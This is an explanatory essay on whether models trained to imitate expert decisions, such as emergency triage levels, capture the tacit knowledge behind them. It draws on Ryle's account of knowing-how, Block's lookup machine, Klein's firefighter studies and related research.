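# Whether imitating expert behavior preserves the knowledge behind it

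## What does it mean to train a model on experts' decisions?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a model learns to act as a demonstrator did, from either stored records or live demonstrations. Researchers call the demonstrator the expert, who can be a driver, a doctor, an insurance auditor or another computer program. The method dates back to the robots and self-driving vehicles of the late 1980s, and engineers have since applied it to medical treatment, video games and writing text. It is attractive because skilled people are scarce and expensive, but organizations often have years of those people's decisions on file.

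It is less clear how much of the expert's knowledge such a model learns along with the decisions. Experts adapt when conditions change, notice odd cases, and sometimes change how the work is done. Much of this draws on tacit knowledge, which is knowledge that a person uses but cannot fully put into words. Tacit knowledge shaped every decision in the training data, but the model may not learn it, because a decision records little of the thinking behind it and quite different thinking can lead to the same decision.

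### Learning from pairs of situation and decision

Behavioral cloning is the simplest kind of imitation learning. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) describes it as supervised learning applied to sequences of decisions. Engineers collect examples that pair a situation with the action the expert took in it. Given a situation, the model assigns a probability to each possible action. A training program compares these probabilities with the expert's choice and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that choice more probable next time. After many passes through the data, the engineers test the model on examples they held back from training.

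Where the actions come from a fixed list, training usually tries to make this quantity small:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ)

N is the number of pairs, and p(aᵢ | sᵢ) is the probability that the model gives to the expert's actual choice aᵢ in situation sᵢ. A pair adds about 0.1 to the sum if that probability is 90%, and about 2.3 if it is 10%. The formula includes nothing else, so it doesn't account for whether the action was wise or turned out well. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe the aim as replicating the expert, not discovering better strategies.

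In emergency department triage, a nurse or doctor assigns each arriving patient a level of urgency, commonly from 1 (treat immediately) to 5 (can safely wait). In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Emergency Department Triage*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) used 133,198 visits to one South Korean university hospital to train and test two models that predicted the level staff had assigned, using only the patient's age, sex, vital signs and pain score. The more accurate model matched the staff exactly in 67.4% of test cases and came within one level in 94.7%. The other, which the researchers preferred because clinicians could more easily follow how it worked, scored 61.0% and 91.6%.

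The within-one-level figures are less impressive than they look because staff had put 52% of the patients at level 3 and another 37% at levels 2 and 4. A rule that assigned level 3 to everybody would also be within one level about 89% of the time. The models did learn more than that, reaching 0.43 and 0.48 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Agreeing with the nurse also doesn't make a model right. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their model learned to reproduce the nurse's misjudgments. Wong and Wong (2026), in *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, cite American data in which 32.2% of triage decisions were wrong, mostly because the patient was given too urgent a level.

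### What the record leaves out

Call the stored situations and decisions the record. Four things are usually missing from it.

The most obvious gap is cues that nobody wrote down. For *Assessments Under Pressure*, Gorick, McGee and Smith (2025) interviewed 11 triage nurses in the United Kingdom. The experienced nurses described watching for changes in skin color, behavior and other non-verbal signs, and becoming uneasy about some patients whose vital signs looked stable. They also interpreted vital signs in context, since a lowish blood pressure may be normal for a very fit person or someone on dialysis. The study relied on the nurses' own accounts and did not measure whether these cues made triage more accurate. Song and colleagues describe the same gap in their model, which would struggle with a stroke patient who has normal vital signs and slurred speech, because speech was not among its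 inputs.

A cue missing from the record still affects the training data through the nurses' decisions. Suppose ten patients have identical records, and nurses put seven of them at level 3 and three at level 2, because those three were grey in the face. The loss is smallest when the model gives all ten patients a 70% probability of level 3 and a 30% probability of level 2. The nurses had a good reason for choosing level 2, but the model can only fit those choices as random variation, because nothing in the training pairs distinguishes them from three careless decisions.

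The record also omits the options that the expert considered and rejected. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis give the example of a car at a crossroads. The entry is "turn right" whether the driver was torn between the two roads or never thought of turning left. Engineers can avoid this loss when they train one neural network to copy another, because the first network gives a probability for each option (80% right and 20% left, say), but human experts don't supply these probabilities with their decisions.

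In *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models*, Holani, Gupta and colleagues (2026) observe that analysts can usually see an expert's final decisions but not the reasons for them. For example, a production planner may know from experience that too many product families in one plant cause bottlenecks, but never have stated this as a rule. Some methods try to infer these reasons from the decisions. Inverse reinforcement learning, for instance, infers a goal that would explain the expert's behavior. This goal is a hypothesis, since several different goals may fit the decisions equally well.

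Recording more detail helps only up to a point. In *Trace2Policy*, Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026) used software to log the windows, clicks and keystrokes of two expert auditors at the Chinese logistics company SF Express over 555 pieces of work. A language model then wrote 62 rules based on these logs. Across five models, decisions made with the rules were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 70.3% without them. Part of the problem was that the experts followed conventions they did not explain. For example, the logs recorded a "C:" at the start of a reviewer's remark, but not that it meant the reviewer was reassigning liability, which amounted to an approval. The auditing system also displayed the current liability code instead of the original one, so the screen did not always show the situation the expert had judged. The researchers found these conventions only by working through the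 errors in several rounds.

Finally, the records lack the outcomes of actions not taken. If a patient assigned to level 4 waits two hours and goes home well, no file shows what would have happened at level 2. A hospital could in principle close much of the other three gaps by using cameras and having nurses note their reasons and alternatives, but it cannot record the outcome of a decision that nobody made. Similar patients who got a different level are some guide, provided that the nurses did not choose that level because of something the record omits.

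### Why language models are not pure imitators

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn by imitating text that people wrote, predicting which words are likely to come next (*Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, 2026). The situation is the text so far, and the action is the next piece of a word. Microsoft AI (2026) trained its model MAI-Thinking-1 on 30 trillion such pieces in this first stage, drawn from web pages, books, academic papers and computer code, and tried to exclude anything an AI had written. This text is a much richer record than a table of triage levels because textbooks and case reports contain experts' reasons, or at least the reasons that experts were able to write down.

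Developers usually train a model further after it has learned to imitate experts. In the standard sequence described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the model first imitates good answers written by people. People then compare pairs of its answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a score) shifts the first model toward answers that people would prefer. Developers also use outcome training, which rewards an action for succeeding, such as producing a program that passes its tests or a correct sum, rather than for matching what an expert did. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI mentions both the composition of the first-stage data and the grading of answers during reinforcement learning.

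Later training stages do not erase what a model learned by imitation. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide for engineers, points out that reinforcement learning can only strengthen attempts a model already makes. Imitation largely determines what those attempts are. But the choice of reward also changes behavior. *Performance and safety of a fine-tuned small language model* describes a pediatric triage model whose developers designed the reward around safety. It made fewer dangerous underestimates of certain kinds than a comparison model, but many more overestimates. So when a current language model handles a strange case well or badly, one cannot attribute this to imitation without knowing how the developers trained it.

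### A triage model and a new disease

In a hypothetical case, a hospital uses only behavioral cloning to train a model on ten years of its nurses' triage decisions. On ordinary days, the model agrees with the nurses about as often as they agree with one another. Then a new infectious disease reaches the city. Patients arrive with a mild cough, little pain and nearly normal vital signs, but six hours later some of them cannot breathe properly. In the training data, nurses assigned patients with similar pain scores and vital signs to level 4, and those patients were fine.

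Researchers would call these cases off-distribution, meaning that such situations are rare in the record or absent from it. The awkward part is that each number on the form may look perfectly familiar. (In tasks with many steps, a copy can also get into unfamiliar situations through its own small mistakes, a process known as compounding error.)

The nurses would probably send the first few of these patients to the waiting room too. They differ from the model in what they might do by the tenth. Four abilities matter here, and together they make a yardstick for any copy of an expert:

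- Handling ordinary cases. The sprained ankles and chest pains keep coming, and someone has to sort them correctly.
- Adapting to new conditions. Once the nurses know about the disease, they judge a mild cough differently, although they have few past cases to go by.
- Noticing anomalies. A nurse may realize that this is the third odd cough of the morning and call a doctor, with no idea yet of what is wrong or which level would be right.
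- Revising the practice. The staff agree on a new rule, for example that every patient with a cough gets a second oxygen reading after an hour, and they drop the rule if it proves useless.

A test on held-out cases from the old record measures the first ability and very little of the others. It can even be misleading about revision. After the nurses change their rule, a model that still matches all the old decisions gets a perfect score, even though it repeats the mistake they corrected.

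COVID-19 put real hospital models in roughly this position. *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift* (Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that predicted which emergency patients a hospital in Southampton, England, would admit. It was trained on visits from before the pandemic. Given one patient who was admitted and one who was not, the model ranked the pair correctly about 86% of the time before the pandemic and only slightly less often, 83%, during its first weeks. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) covers six years of a similar model's performance in Western Australia. The model's worst quarter coincided with the first major local wave of COVID-19. Over the six years, its forecast of beds needed was off by an average of 7.4 a day, compared with 4.0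 for a version that the researchers retrained every six months.

Neither study shows what would happen in the invented hospital. Both models predicted admission rather than urgency, and both used information that triage staff entered during the pandemic. Nurses who had already adapted supplied part of the input, which may be one reason the models held up as well as they did.

### Performance, method and knowledge

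People who ask whether a model has captured an expert's skill may be asking whether it performs as well as the expert, whether it works in the same way, or whether it contains the expert's knowledge.

A model's performance depends on the results of its decisions, but it is often measured by how well they agree with an expert's. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026) compared 10,030 decisions by two triage tools built on language models with the recorded urgency levels. The better tool matched 57.5% of those levels, but it gave too low an urgency to 67.1% of the patients recorded at the most urgent level. An average can hide a weakness in the cases where mistakes do the most harm, so the researchers also had clinicians rate the tools' advice and the questions the tools asked.

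A model that matches experts' decisions may not reach them the way the experts do. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues that matching people's decisions is evidence that a model can predict them, but that a claim about how people decide needs further evidence. The triage model might rely on the pain score where a nurse relies on the patient's face, and the two would agree as long as the score and the expression went together. The model's method isn't necessarily worse for being different, since two good nurses may also rely on different cues.

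The hardest of the three questions is whether the copy knows what the expert knew, partly because people disagree about what counts as knowing. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing that something is the case, and a triage nurse has both kinds of knowledge. People who equate know-how with reliable results on typical patients could credit the model with it before the new disease arrives, while those who think knowing how to do triage includes recognizing when the usual signs have stopped working would wait to see the other three abilities.

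## Does reproducing skilled behavior count as knowing how?

Ryle's account of know-how gives some support to both answers. He held that people show what they know how to do by doing it, not by explaining it, which seems to favor crediting know-how to a model that sorts patients well but cannot explain its decisions. But he also held that a flawless performance may be habit rather than know-how.

### Ryle's case against rules in the head

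Ryle was attacking what he called the intellectualist legend, the view that an action is intelligent only because the person first considers some truth or rule about how to act and then carries it out. On this view, a good chess player differs from a bad one in knowing more truths about chess. In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Ryle (1945) imagines a clever player who teaches a stupid opponent every rule and tactical tip he can. The opponent memorizes and recites them all but may still play stupidly, because he does not see which tip fits the position or how to apply it. People can also act skillfully without knowing any rules for what they are doing. In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle (1949) points out that witty people have no recipe for jokes, and that people avoided fallacies long before Aristotle wrote down the rules of logic.

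His main argument assumes that the legend is true and derives an absurd result from it:

1. Suppose an action is intelligent only if the person first considers, intelligently, a proposition about how to do it.
2. Considering a proposition is itself something that people do well or badly. Someone about to save a drowning man has to think of a relevant maxim, and not of a cooking recipe.
3. By step 1, the rescuer must therefore first consider another proposition, about which maxim to consider.
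4. The same goes for that act of considering, and so on without end, so nobody could ever begin to act intelligently.

People do act intelligently, so step 1 must be false. At least some actions are intelligent because of how a person does them, not because of thinking that came before.

If Ryle is right, not being given the rules does not prevent a model trained by imitation from knowing how to do triage. Ryle describes a boy who learns chess without ever hearing the rules, by watching other people's moves and noticing which of his own they accept. The boy knows how to play if he normally makes permitted moves, avoids forbidden ones and protests when his opponent makes one. Behavioral cloning gives a model only part of this training, because it penalizes a good alternative to the expert's choice in the same way as a blunder.

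### Drill, training and the frozen model

Ryle says that a skilled person applies a standard rather than merely satisfying it, and is ready to correct lapses, improve on successes and learn from other people's examples. A well-regulated clock keeps good time and a well-drilled circus seal performs its tricks flawlessly, but they only satisfy a standard, and nobody calls them intelligent.

He connects this difference to two ways of learning. Recruits learn to slope arms by drill, repeating the movement until it is automatic. Soldiers learn to shoot or read maps by training, which includes some drill but also uses the teacher's criticism and example to develop the pupil's own judgment. Drill produces habits, in which each performance is "a replica of its predecessors", whereas in an intelligent practice earlier performances modify later ones. A mountaineer crossing icy rocks in the dark tries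 things out, avoids repeating mistakes and keeps any trick that works, so he is still learning to walk in those conditions as he walks.

An observer cannot tell from one success whether it came from skill or luck. If a soldier hits the bull's-eye through skill, he can get near it again when the wind strengthens or the target moves. If his second shot goes wide, the next few will probably land closer. He can also advise the soldier beside him. Ryle thought a modest number of such varied performances was usually enough to distinguish skill from luck.

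Tsai (2022), in *Habit*, summarizes Ryle's contrast by defining habit as repeated, automatic and uniform, and skill as modified, mindful and multiform. A machine can have some features of habit without having all of them. A triage model is not uniform in the way a reflex is, because it can assign reasonable levels to combinations of age, pulse and pain that nobody has recorded before. But engineers often freeze a model's internal numbers after training, so its earlier decisions don't change how it makes later ones. If ten patients with the same readings and symptoms arrive in one morning and the first nine get much worse, the frozen model will still treat the tenth exactly as it treated the first. By Ryle's criterion, that decision merely replicates the earlier ones, however accurate the model was the year before.

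An adaptive model might do better, since the criterion doesn't require a brain. If developers keep updating a model on the results of its own decisions, its earlier performances modify its later ones. Retraining it on the nurses' latest decisions is a weaker case, because the nurses detect the lapses and the model copies their decisions. A language model can also change course within a conversation when someone corrects it, even though its weights stay the same. It is harder to say whether any of this amounts to judgment, since Ryle's skilled person is also trying to get things right.

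Bäckström and Gustafsson (2017), in *Skill, Drill, and Intelligent Performance*, read Ryle as saying that skill differs from habit in kind, and is not unintelligent behavior with an extra feature added. If so, attaching an update routine to a replica would not be enough to make it skilled. They also stress that Ryle saw learning as preparation for varied demands. A child who can only recite the multiplication tables has barely begun to learn them, and should also be able to say how many toes there are in a room with six people. Being prepared in this way need not involve pausing to reflect. Ryle thought that a tennis player exercises judgment in the middle of a rally, whereas the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus held that judgment gives way once a skill becomes effortless.

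The line could also be drawn less sharply. Tsai discusses Nathan Brett's objection that even the habit of walking down a street includes steering around curbs and other pedestrians, often without attention. Tsai first responds by limiting the definition to "pure" or "blind" habits. That leaves room for habits that adapt within a familiar range, and a frozen triage model seems closer to these than to the seal's tricks.

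### The intellectualist reply

In *Knowing How* (2001), the philosophers Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson revived the view that Ryle had attacked, arguing that knowledge-how is a kind of knowledge-that. On their account, to know how to swim is to know, of some way of swimming, that it is a way for you to swim. Much of their argument rests on grammar. In "Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle", the words after "knows" form an embedded question, and standard theories of meaning imply that Hannah knows an answer to it.

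Intellectualists escape Ryle's regress by denying that people must think about a truth before using it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* gives Carl Ginet's example of someone who leaves a room by turning the knob and pushing the door. This person uses the knowledge that doors open that way but need not say so, even silently. Ryle's defenders respond that people can be more or less intelligent in applying the right piece of knowledge even when they don't apply it on purpose, as when a driver remembers to check the blind spot. If applying knowledge intelligently also requires know-how, the regress starts again.

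Swimming is a difficult case for intellectualists, who hold that knowing how to do something means knowing that some way of doing it is a way for you to do it. Suppose you can't swim, and an instructor points at a swimmer and correctly tells you, "That is a way in which you could swim too." You believe the instructor, so you now know that this is a way for you to swim, but you would still drown if you tried.

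Stanley and Williamson reply that you know the right fact but not in the right way. A man who doesn't recognize himself in a mirror may believe "that man's trousers are on fire" without believing "my trousers are on fire." Philosophers call these two ways of grasping the same fact modes of presentation. On their account, a swimmer grasps the fact about swimming under a practical mode of presentation, while you grasp it only by pointing.

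Critics doubt that practical modes of presentation explain much. John Koethe worried that they bring in know-how under another name. Glick, in *Practical modes of presentation*, thinks this objection largely fails but raises a related one. A pianist can think of her finger movements as "these movements", but perhaps only because she already knows how to make them. Her practical thought would then result from her know-how rather than constitute it. Julia Tanney, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*, thinks the regress returns here too, because one can still ask what makes a person grasp the fact under the correct mode.

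Stanley later tried to explain knowing how without practical modes of presentation. He suggested that knowing how to swim means knowing that this is how you could swim in your present physical state, and not merely after lessons. Glick's counterexample is Mary, a strong swimmer who forgets how to swim. She watches a video of herself swimming the day before and learns that this is how she can swim in her present physical state, but she would still drown if she got into the water.

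Carlotta Pavese, another intellectualist, has a more concrete proposal, modeled on computer programs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she suggests that people represent a task practically when they break it down into the smallest operations they can carry out. This is much clearer, but it makes the ability to do the task part of representing it practically, and Stanley and Williamson had denied that know-how requires ability. The swimming case seems hard to answer without bringing ability into the account. Still, the grammatical argument remains. Noë (2005), in *Against intellectualism*, says that Stanley and Williamson give no reason to take their thesis seriously, but as Glick points out, he does not show which step of that argument is wrong.

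Neither side requires a model that performs well to state rules, but they look for different evidence that it knows how. A follower of Ryle would look at how the model performs when conditions change. An intellectualist would want to know whether the model represents the fact that this is a way to sort patients, and whether that representation guides its decisions. The SF Express auditing experiment, in which written rules did not improve the models' decisions, gives each side some support. The models had rules and could not apply them well, like Ryle's stupid chess player, but part of what they lacked was information, such as what "C:" meant.

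### A machine with all the right answers

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block devised an imaginary machine to refute the view that a system is intelligent if it would respond sensibly to anything at all, whatever its internal details. A huge team of programmers lists every conversation that two parties could type in an hour in which one party's replies are all sensible. They might decide to answer as Block's Aunt Bertha would. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. It repeats this at every turn, matching the whole conversation so far.

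Block's imagined machine would reply sensibly to anything, yet he says it "has the intelligence of a toaster" because its programmers did all the thinking beforehand. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's games are brilliant, but the intelligence behind them is the grandmasters'.

Nobody could build the machine. Block considers a rough estimate of 10<sup>1500</sup> conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only needs to be logically possible, because he is attacking a view about what intelligence means. This seems right, and it exposes a limit of any purely behavioral reading of Ryle's criterion. The table's later replies depend on everything said earlier, so it would appear to accept corrections and learn from them. It would pass the yardstick's tests for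 all four abilities, as long as the programmers had foreseen the new disease.

Real models differ because their records are tiny by comparison. A triage form with 100 possible ages, two sexes, 11 pain scores and five vital signs with 50 possible readings each allows almost 690 billion combinations. Many would never occur, but a record of 133,198 visits, the size of the South Korean one, covers at most about one in five million. A model that only looked up old cases would fail for most new patients. Real models therefore have to generalize, and it is an open question whether they do so as a good nurse would. Block thought that a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems could have intelligence of its own, just as children's intelligence is not their parents'.

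### Copying movements and taking part in a practice

Whether copying is enough may also depend on the action. In *The Shape of Actions* (1998), the sociologist Harry Collins and the philosopher Martin Kusch distinguish two types of action. In mimeomorphic actions, such as a military salute, people aim to behave in much the same way each time. Someone who didn't know what a salute was for could reproduce it by copying the movements. In polimorphic actions, such as greeting a colleague, the right behavior depends on the social situation. Repeating the same greeting every morning would soon seem strange, and words that one person takes as a joke might insult another. To get these actions right, a person has to understand the society in which they take place.

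Triage mixes mimeomorphic actions, which can be reproduced by copying the behavior, with polimorphic ones, which depend on understanding the social context. Counting a pulse is close to mimeomorphic, but deciding whether a frightened patient is playing down the pain is polimorphic. Social context also mattered in the auditors' remarks, where "C:" counted as an approval only because the people in that office treated it as one.

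The distinction is less damaging to modern imitation learning than it first appears, because a model learns which behavior went with which situation rather than copying fixed movements, and a large collection of text describes many social situations. But social conventions change, so a model that learned them from a record may need some continuing contact with the people changing them.

### Tacit knowledge inside a network

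If internal processing matters, one can ask what sort of processing would count. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can have tacit knowledge in a technical sense that the philosopher Martin Davies defined in 1990. Davies wanted something stronger than behavior that happens to fit a rule, and weaker than a rule written out inside the system. A network that tells cats from dogs may fit the rule "pointy ears mean cat" and equally well the rule "slit pupils mean cat". Its answers on ordinary pictures don't reveal which rule, if either, describes what goes on inside. Davies set three conditions for tacit knowledge:

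- Semantic description: the system's inputs and outputs stand for something, as words do.
- Causal systematicity: when several inputs follow the same pattern of meaning, one shared internal mechanism produces the outputs. A network that answers "Paris" to a dozen questions about the Eiffel Tower should not rely on a dozen separately memorized pairs.
- Syntactic structure: those inputs share a property inside the network that brings the shared mechanism into play. (This has nothing to do with grammar.)

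Block's machine fails the second condition because it stores each conversation separately. Davies thought that neural networks failed the third. A network's internal pattern for "coffee" differs between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so there may be no common property to trigger a common mechanism. Budding proposes relaxing this condition. Language models convert words into lists of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings, and she argues that this similarity is enough if it leads to similar processing.

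Her main evidence is a 2022 experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues on GPT-J, an early language model. They disrupted the network's activity until it got a fact wrong, then restored the activity piece by piece to see which parts brought the right answer back. They then edited one of those parts to change a fact, for instance so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The change usually carried over to differently worded prompts and mostly left unrelated facts alone, as expected if a single mechanism served many inputs.

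The most serious objection is that edits in other places worked about as well, as Peter Hase and colleagues found in a 2023 follow-up. A successful edit therefore does not show that the researchers found the mechanism the model normally uses. Budding accepts that the tracing method may be unreliable and that a fact may be spread over several layers of the network, and calls the evidence preliminary. Davies's original worry still applies in a milder form, because closeness is a matter of degree and the edits did not carry over perfectly.

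Besides, the location of the Eiffel Tower is a fact, not a skill. For triage, we would want to know whether a single mechanism for recognizing failing breathing produces the urgent levels given to patients with asthma, pneumonia and choking. Even then, it might be the wrong mechanism. Budding mentions an image model that systematically recognized horses by a watermark on the training pictures rather than by the horses themselves.

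### What is left for experiment

Philosophical argument has shown that the hospital model's inability to state rules does not rule out its knowing how to do triage, and that its agreement with nurses on ordinary patients does not prove that it knows how. No experiment is likely to decide whether a swimmer's practical grasp of swimming is knowledge of a fact, since both sides expect the swimmer to float and the instructor's pupil to sink.

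Experiments can test whether a particular model corrects its own errors, whether it copes when familiar signs change their meaning, and whether its decisions come from one internal mechanism or many separate ones. The results may well be mixed, and know-how can be partial. Ryle, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thought it normal to say that somebody knows in part how to do something. A frozen model might know how to sort sprained ankles from heart attacks but not what to make of the third patient with an odd cough in one morning.

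## How do experts notice that a case is unusual?

A nurse can find the third cough of the morning odd only if she has some expectation of what happens on an ordinary morning. Such expectations are central to a theory of expert decisions that the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues developed in the 1980s by interviewing fire officers.

### Decisions at a fire

Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed 26 officers with an average of 23.2 years in firefighting. The officers described 32 incidents, most of them fires, that had been unusual or hard to command. Each officer first told the whole story without interruption. The interviewers then drew up a timeline and went through every point at which the officer could have acted differently, asking what he had noticed, which options he considered and why he acted as he did.

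Officers seldom compared options, although the researchers had expected them to narrow the choice to two and compare those. At 127 of the 156 decision points (81%), they recognized the situation, nearly always as a familiar type of fire rather than a repeat of one particular fire, and did what that type called for. They compared options at 18 and had to invent a course of action at 11. They made 78% of the decisions in under a minute. Many didn't feel they had decided anything, and to establish that there had been an alternative, the interviewers sometimes had to ask what a foolish novice might have done. Eight of the 18 comparisons came from a week-long fire at an oil pumping station, which was unlike anything the local officers had dealt with.

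Klein and his colleagues called their account the recognition-primed decision model. It works roughly as follows:

1. The officer takes in cues, such as the color of the smoke and the layout of the building, and recognizes a familiar type of situation.
2. With recognition come goals, an understanding of what is causing what, cues to watch, expectations of what will happen next, and a usual action with one or two alternatives behind it.
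3. If there is some doubt about the action, the officer imagines carrying it out. He goes ahead if it works in his imagination, and otherwise changes it or tries the next one.
4. If events don't match his expectations, he looks for another explanation of what is going on, and the process begins again.

One officer had to rescue a semi-conscious woman hanging from the supports of a sign below a highway overpass. He pictured using the standard harness, which fastens at the front, and saw that turning her over would endanger her and his crew. The next standard device had the same drawback. Then he thought of the belts that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which fasten from behind, and sent for one. This took him less than a minute, and he never compared two options side by side. But he failed to imagine that the belt, made to fit over a thick protective coat, would be too loose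 on her. She slipped through it and fell, luckily into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. He realized only afterwards that he could have used a simple rope.

Experts' expectations can be quite exact. At a plastics factory, a fire officer aimed his hoses at the source of the smoke. He knew the smoke should turn whitish within 30 to 60 seconds if he was hitting the heart of the fire. It didn't, so he concluded that the fire was burning further inside.

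In another case, an officer led his men into a burning house and sprayed what looked like the main fire, at the back, with little effect. The house was getting very hot but was also very quiet. He had no idea what was happening, but he ordered everybody out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The main fire had been in the basement. The officer credited a sixth sense. Klein and colleagues suggest that the mismatch was itself the cue, because heat, noise and the effect of water normally go together. It is important that he acted on the anomaly before he could diagnose it.

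Only three of the 156 decisions began with a mismatch like this, so the evidence for the fourth step is thin. Smaller revisions were more common, and in most incidents new information changed the officer's goals three to five times. All of these accounts come from memory, and the officer in the burning house already knew about the basement when he told his story. The researchers also had to infer many of the decision points and did not formally check whether different coders would classify them alike. They tried not to lead the people they interviewed. They asked first about deliberate comparison and turned to other explanations only when they found none.

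### Sick babies and misleading error codes

Nurses in neonatal intensive care can sometimes tell that a baby is developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests are positive. Kahneman and Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) describes a study of this skill by Crandall and Getchell-Reiter. At first the nurses couldn't explain how they recognized the infections. When the researchers took them through particular cases, they found that the nurses relied on a variety of signs, including some that no nursing or medical publication had yet described. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so they would have reassured a nurse who relied on her knowledge of adult patients. Researchers later confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital and used them to create a course for newcomers. This kind of interview is still in use. *Using the Delphi technique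 and critical decisions method* (2026), for example, uses it to write training scenarios on recognizing sepsis.

These nurses recognized a rare pattern they had met before, whereas the officer in the burning house noticed that the situation fit no pattern he knew. A model could in principle learn the nurses' pattern by imitation, given enough examples that included the right cues. It is much less clear what examples would teach it to do what the officer did.

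The nurse studies are also limited because interviews about memorable cases don't show how often a nurse worried about a baby who turned out to be fine. The researchers also didn't necessarily select experts for their accuracy. For *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses Patient Assessment Skills*, Miletello (1995) chose 14 experts who had at least five years in neonatal intensive care and whose managers had nominated them.

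Photocopier repair shows what can happen after somebody notices an anomaly. The anthropologist Julian Orr studied Xerox technicians in the 1980s, and Brand's *The Soul of Maintaining a New Machine* retells a story Orr heard them exchange. It involved the dicorotron, a part that helps control the electric fields that put the image on the paper. Xerox had introduced a new circuit board that no longer burned out when a dicorotron short-circuited. Instead, the machine crashed and displayed the code E053, which indicated a blown circuit breaker and could have many causes. The manual's list of parts to replace for that code didn't include dicorotrons, so a technician could replace every part on the list and the machine would still crash.

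Occasionally a second code, F066, also appeared, and the manual's entry for it did lead to the dicorotrons. The senior technician who told the story had spent four hours on the fault with a colleague before they saw both codes together. Orr found that technicians solved most hard problems this way, by reinterpreting facts they already had and then investigating further, often with a second person present. They also tried to work out what each test in the manual was for. They disliked swapping parts until a fault went away, because then they learned nothing for next time.

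Technicians who heard the story could recognize the fault without spending four hours on it. In terms of the four abilities, the pair noticed an anomaly and the group then revised its practice, although the manual stayed the same.

### Routine and adaptive experts

Some very skilled people would have been stuck at E053. In *Two Courses of Expertise*, Hatano and Inagaki (1984) distinguish routine experts, who are fast and accurate as long as the materials and conditions stay the same, from adaptive experts, who also understand why their procedures work. Adaptive experts can explain the principle behind a method, or at least judge whether a variation would be suitable and change the method when circumstances change.

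Hatano and Inagaki's example of routine expertise is an amateur who grows African violets by following instructions in a greenhouse with automatic control of temperature and humidity. The gardener may grow splendid flowers without knowing what conditions suit them or what is in the fertilizer. A farmer working outdoors has to cope with unusual weather, plant disease, and plants that grow at different rates. The farmer must adjust the method each year and can see the effect. Hatano and Inagaki think this built-in variation is one reason some people become adaptive experts, though they present the idea as speculation with little evidence.

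Routine expertise can still be remarkable. Hatano and his colleagues studied masters of mental arithmetic who calculate on an imagined abacus. These masters could repeat 15 digits forward or backward, but they could remember no more than the usual seven or so letters or names of fruit.

A model that imitates a routine expert and handles ordinary cases equally well may have lost very little, since the expert would also have failed on unusual cases. Much more could be lost if the expert is adaptive, but a record of decisions may not show which kind of expert made them, because the farmer and the greenhouse gardener could make the same decisions while conditions are stable.

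### What reaches the record

Suppose a fire department logged the basement fire the way a hospital logs triage. The entries might read: house fire, water on the rear, water again, crew ordered out. The timing of the order to leave suggests that something changed, but the log leaves out the heat and the quiet. Sensors could have recorded both, but not what the officer expected the water to do.

When events match an expert's expectation, the expert doesn't change the plan, so the log doesn't show that there was an expectation. If the smoke at the plastics factory had whitened on time, the log would have shown a hose turned on and left on, as if nobody had been watching the smoke. A nurse who feels uneasy about a baby, checks on it more often and finds nothing wrong may also leave no trace in the records. For the overpass rescue, the log would contain only "ladder belt", and a model trained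 on it would learn to choose the one device that the officer later wished he had not used.

The copier technicians' record would be more useful. If enough of them wrote down E053 and a new dicorotron, behavioral cloning could learn the connection, and the model would then give better advice than the manual. But it would not have learned how the technicians came to distrust the manual. When the next upgrade produced a different misleading code, the model would have no basis for advice until somebody had solved that problem too.

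Mismatches are also rare. They prompted three of the officers' 156 decisions in incidents that the researchers had picked for their difficulty, and they are presumably rarer in everyday work. A model that got those three wrong and everything else right would agree with the officers 98% of the time. Behavioral cloning averages errors over all the pairs, so it does little to correct a model's mistakes in such cases.

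A more detailed record could make up for some of this. Given continuous readings of heat, sound and smoke, engineers could train a model to predict the next reading and raise an alarm when the actual reading was very improbable. The model would then have expectations of a sort, but it would have learned them from how fires behave rather than by imitating officers' decisions. It might also raise alarms about many oddities that an officer would rightly ignore.

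### When experts get it wrong

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing that confident professionals make bad intuitive judgments, while Klein studied professionals whose intuitions were good. When they wrote an article together, they were surprised to find that they mostly agreed. They concluded that intuition should be trusted only when the environment is regular enough to offer valid cues and the person has had enough practice and feedback to learn them.

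Firefighting and neonatal nursing seem to meet the first condition, since there are probably early signs that a building will collapse or that a baby is getting an infection. Stock-picking probably doesn't, because if public information predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it. Philip Tetlock's long study of political forecasting found that highly educated experts were no better at long-range predictions than untrained newspaper readers.

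People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein mention an early 20th-century physician who seemed able to predict which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he gave them the disease. A model trained on his records would learn to make the same predictions, and later entries would seem to confirm them.

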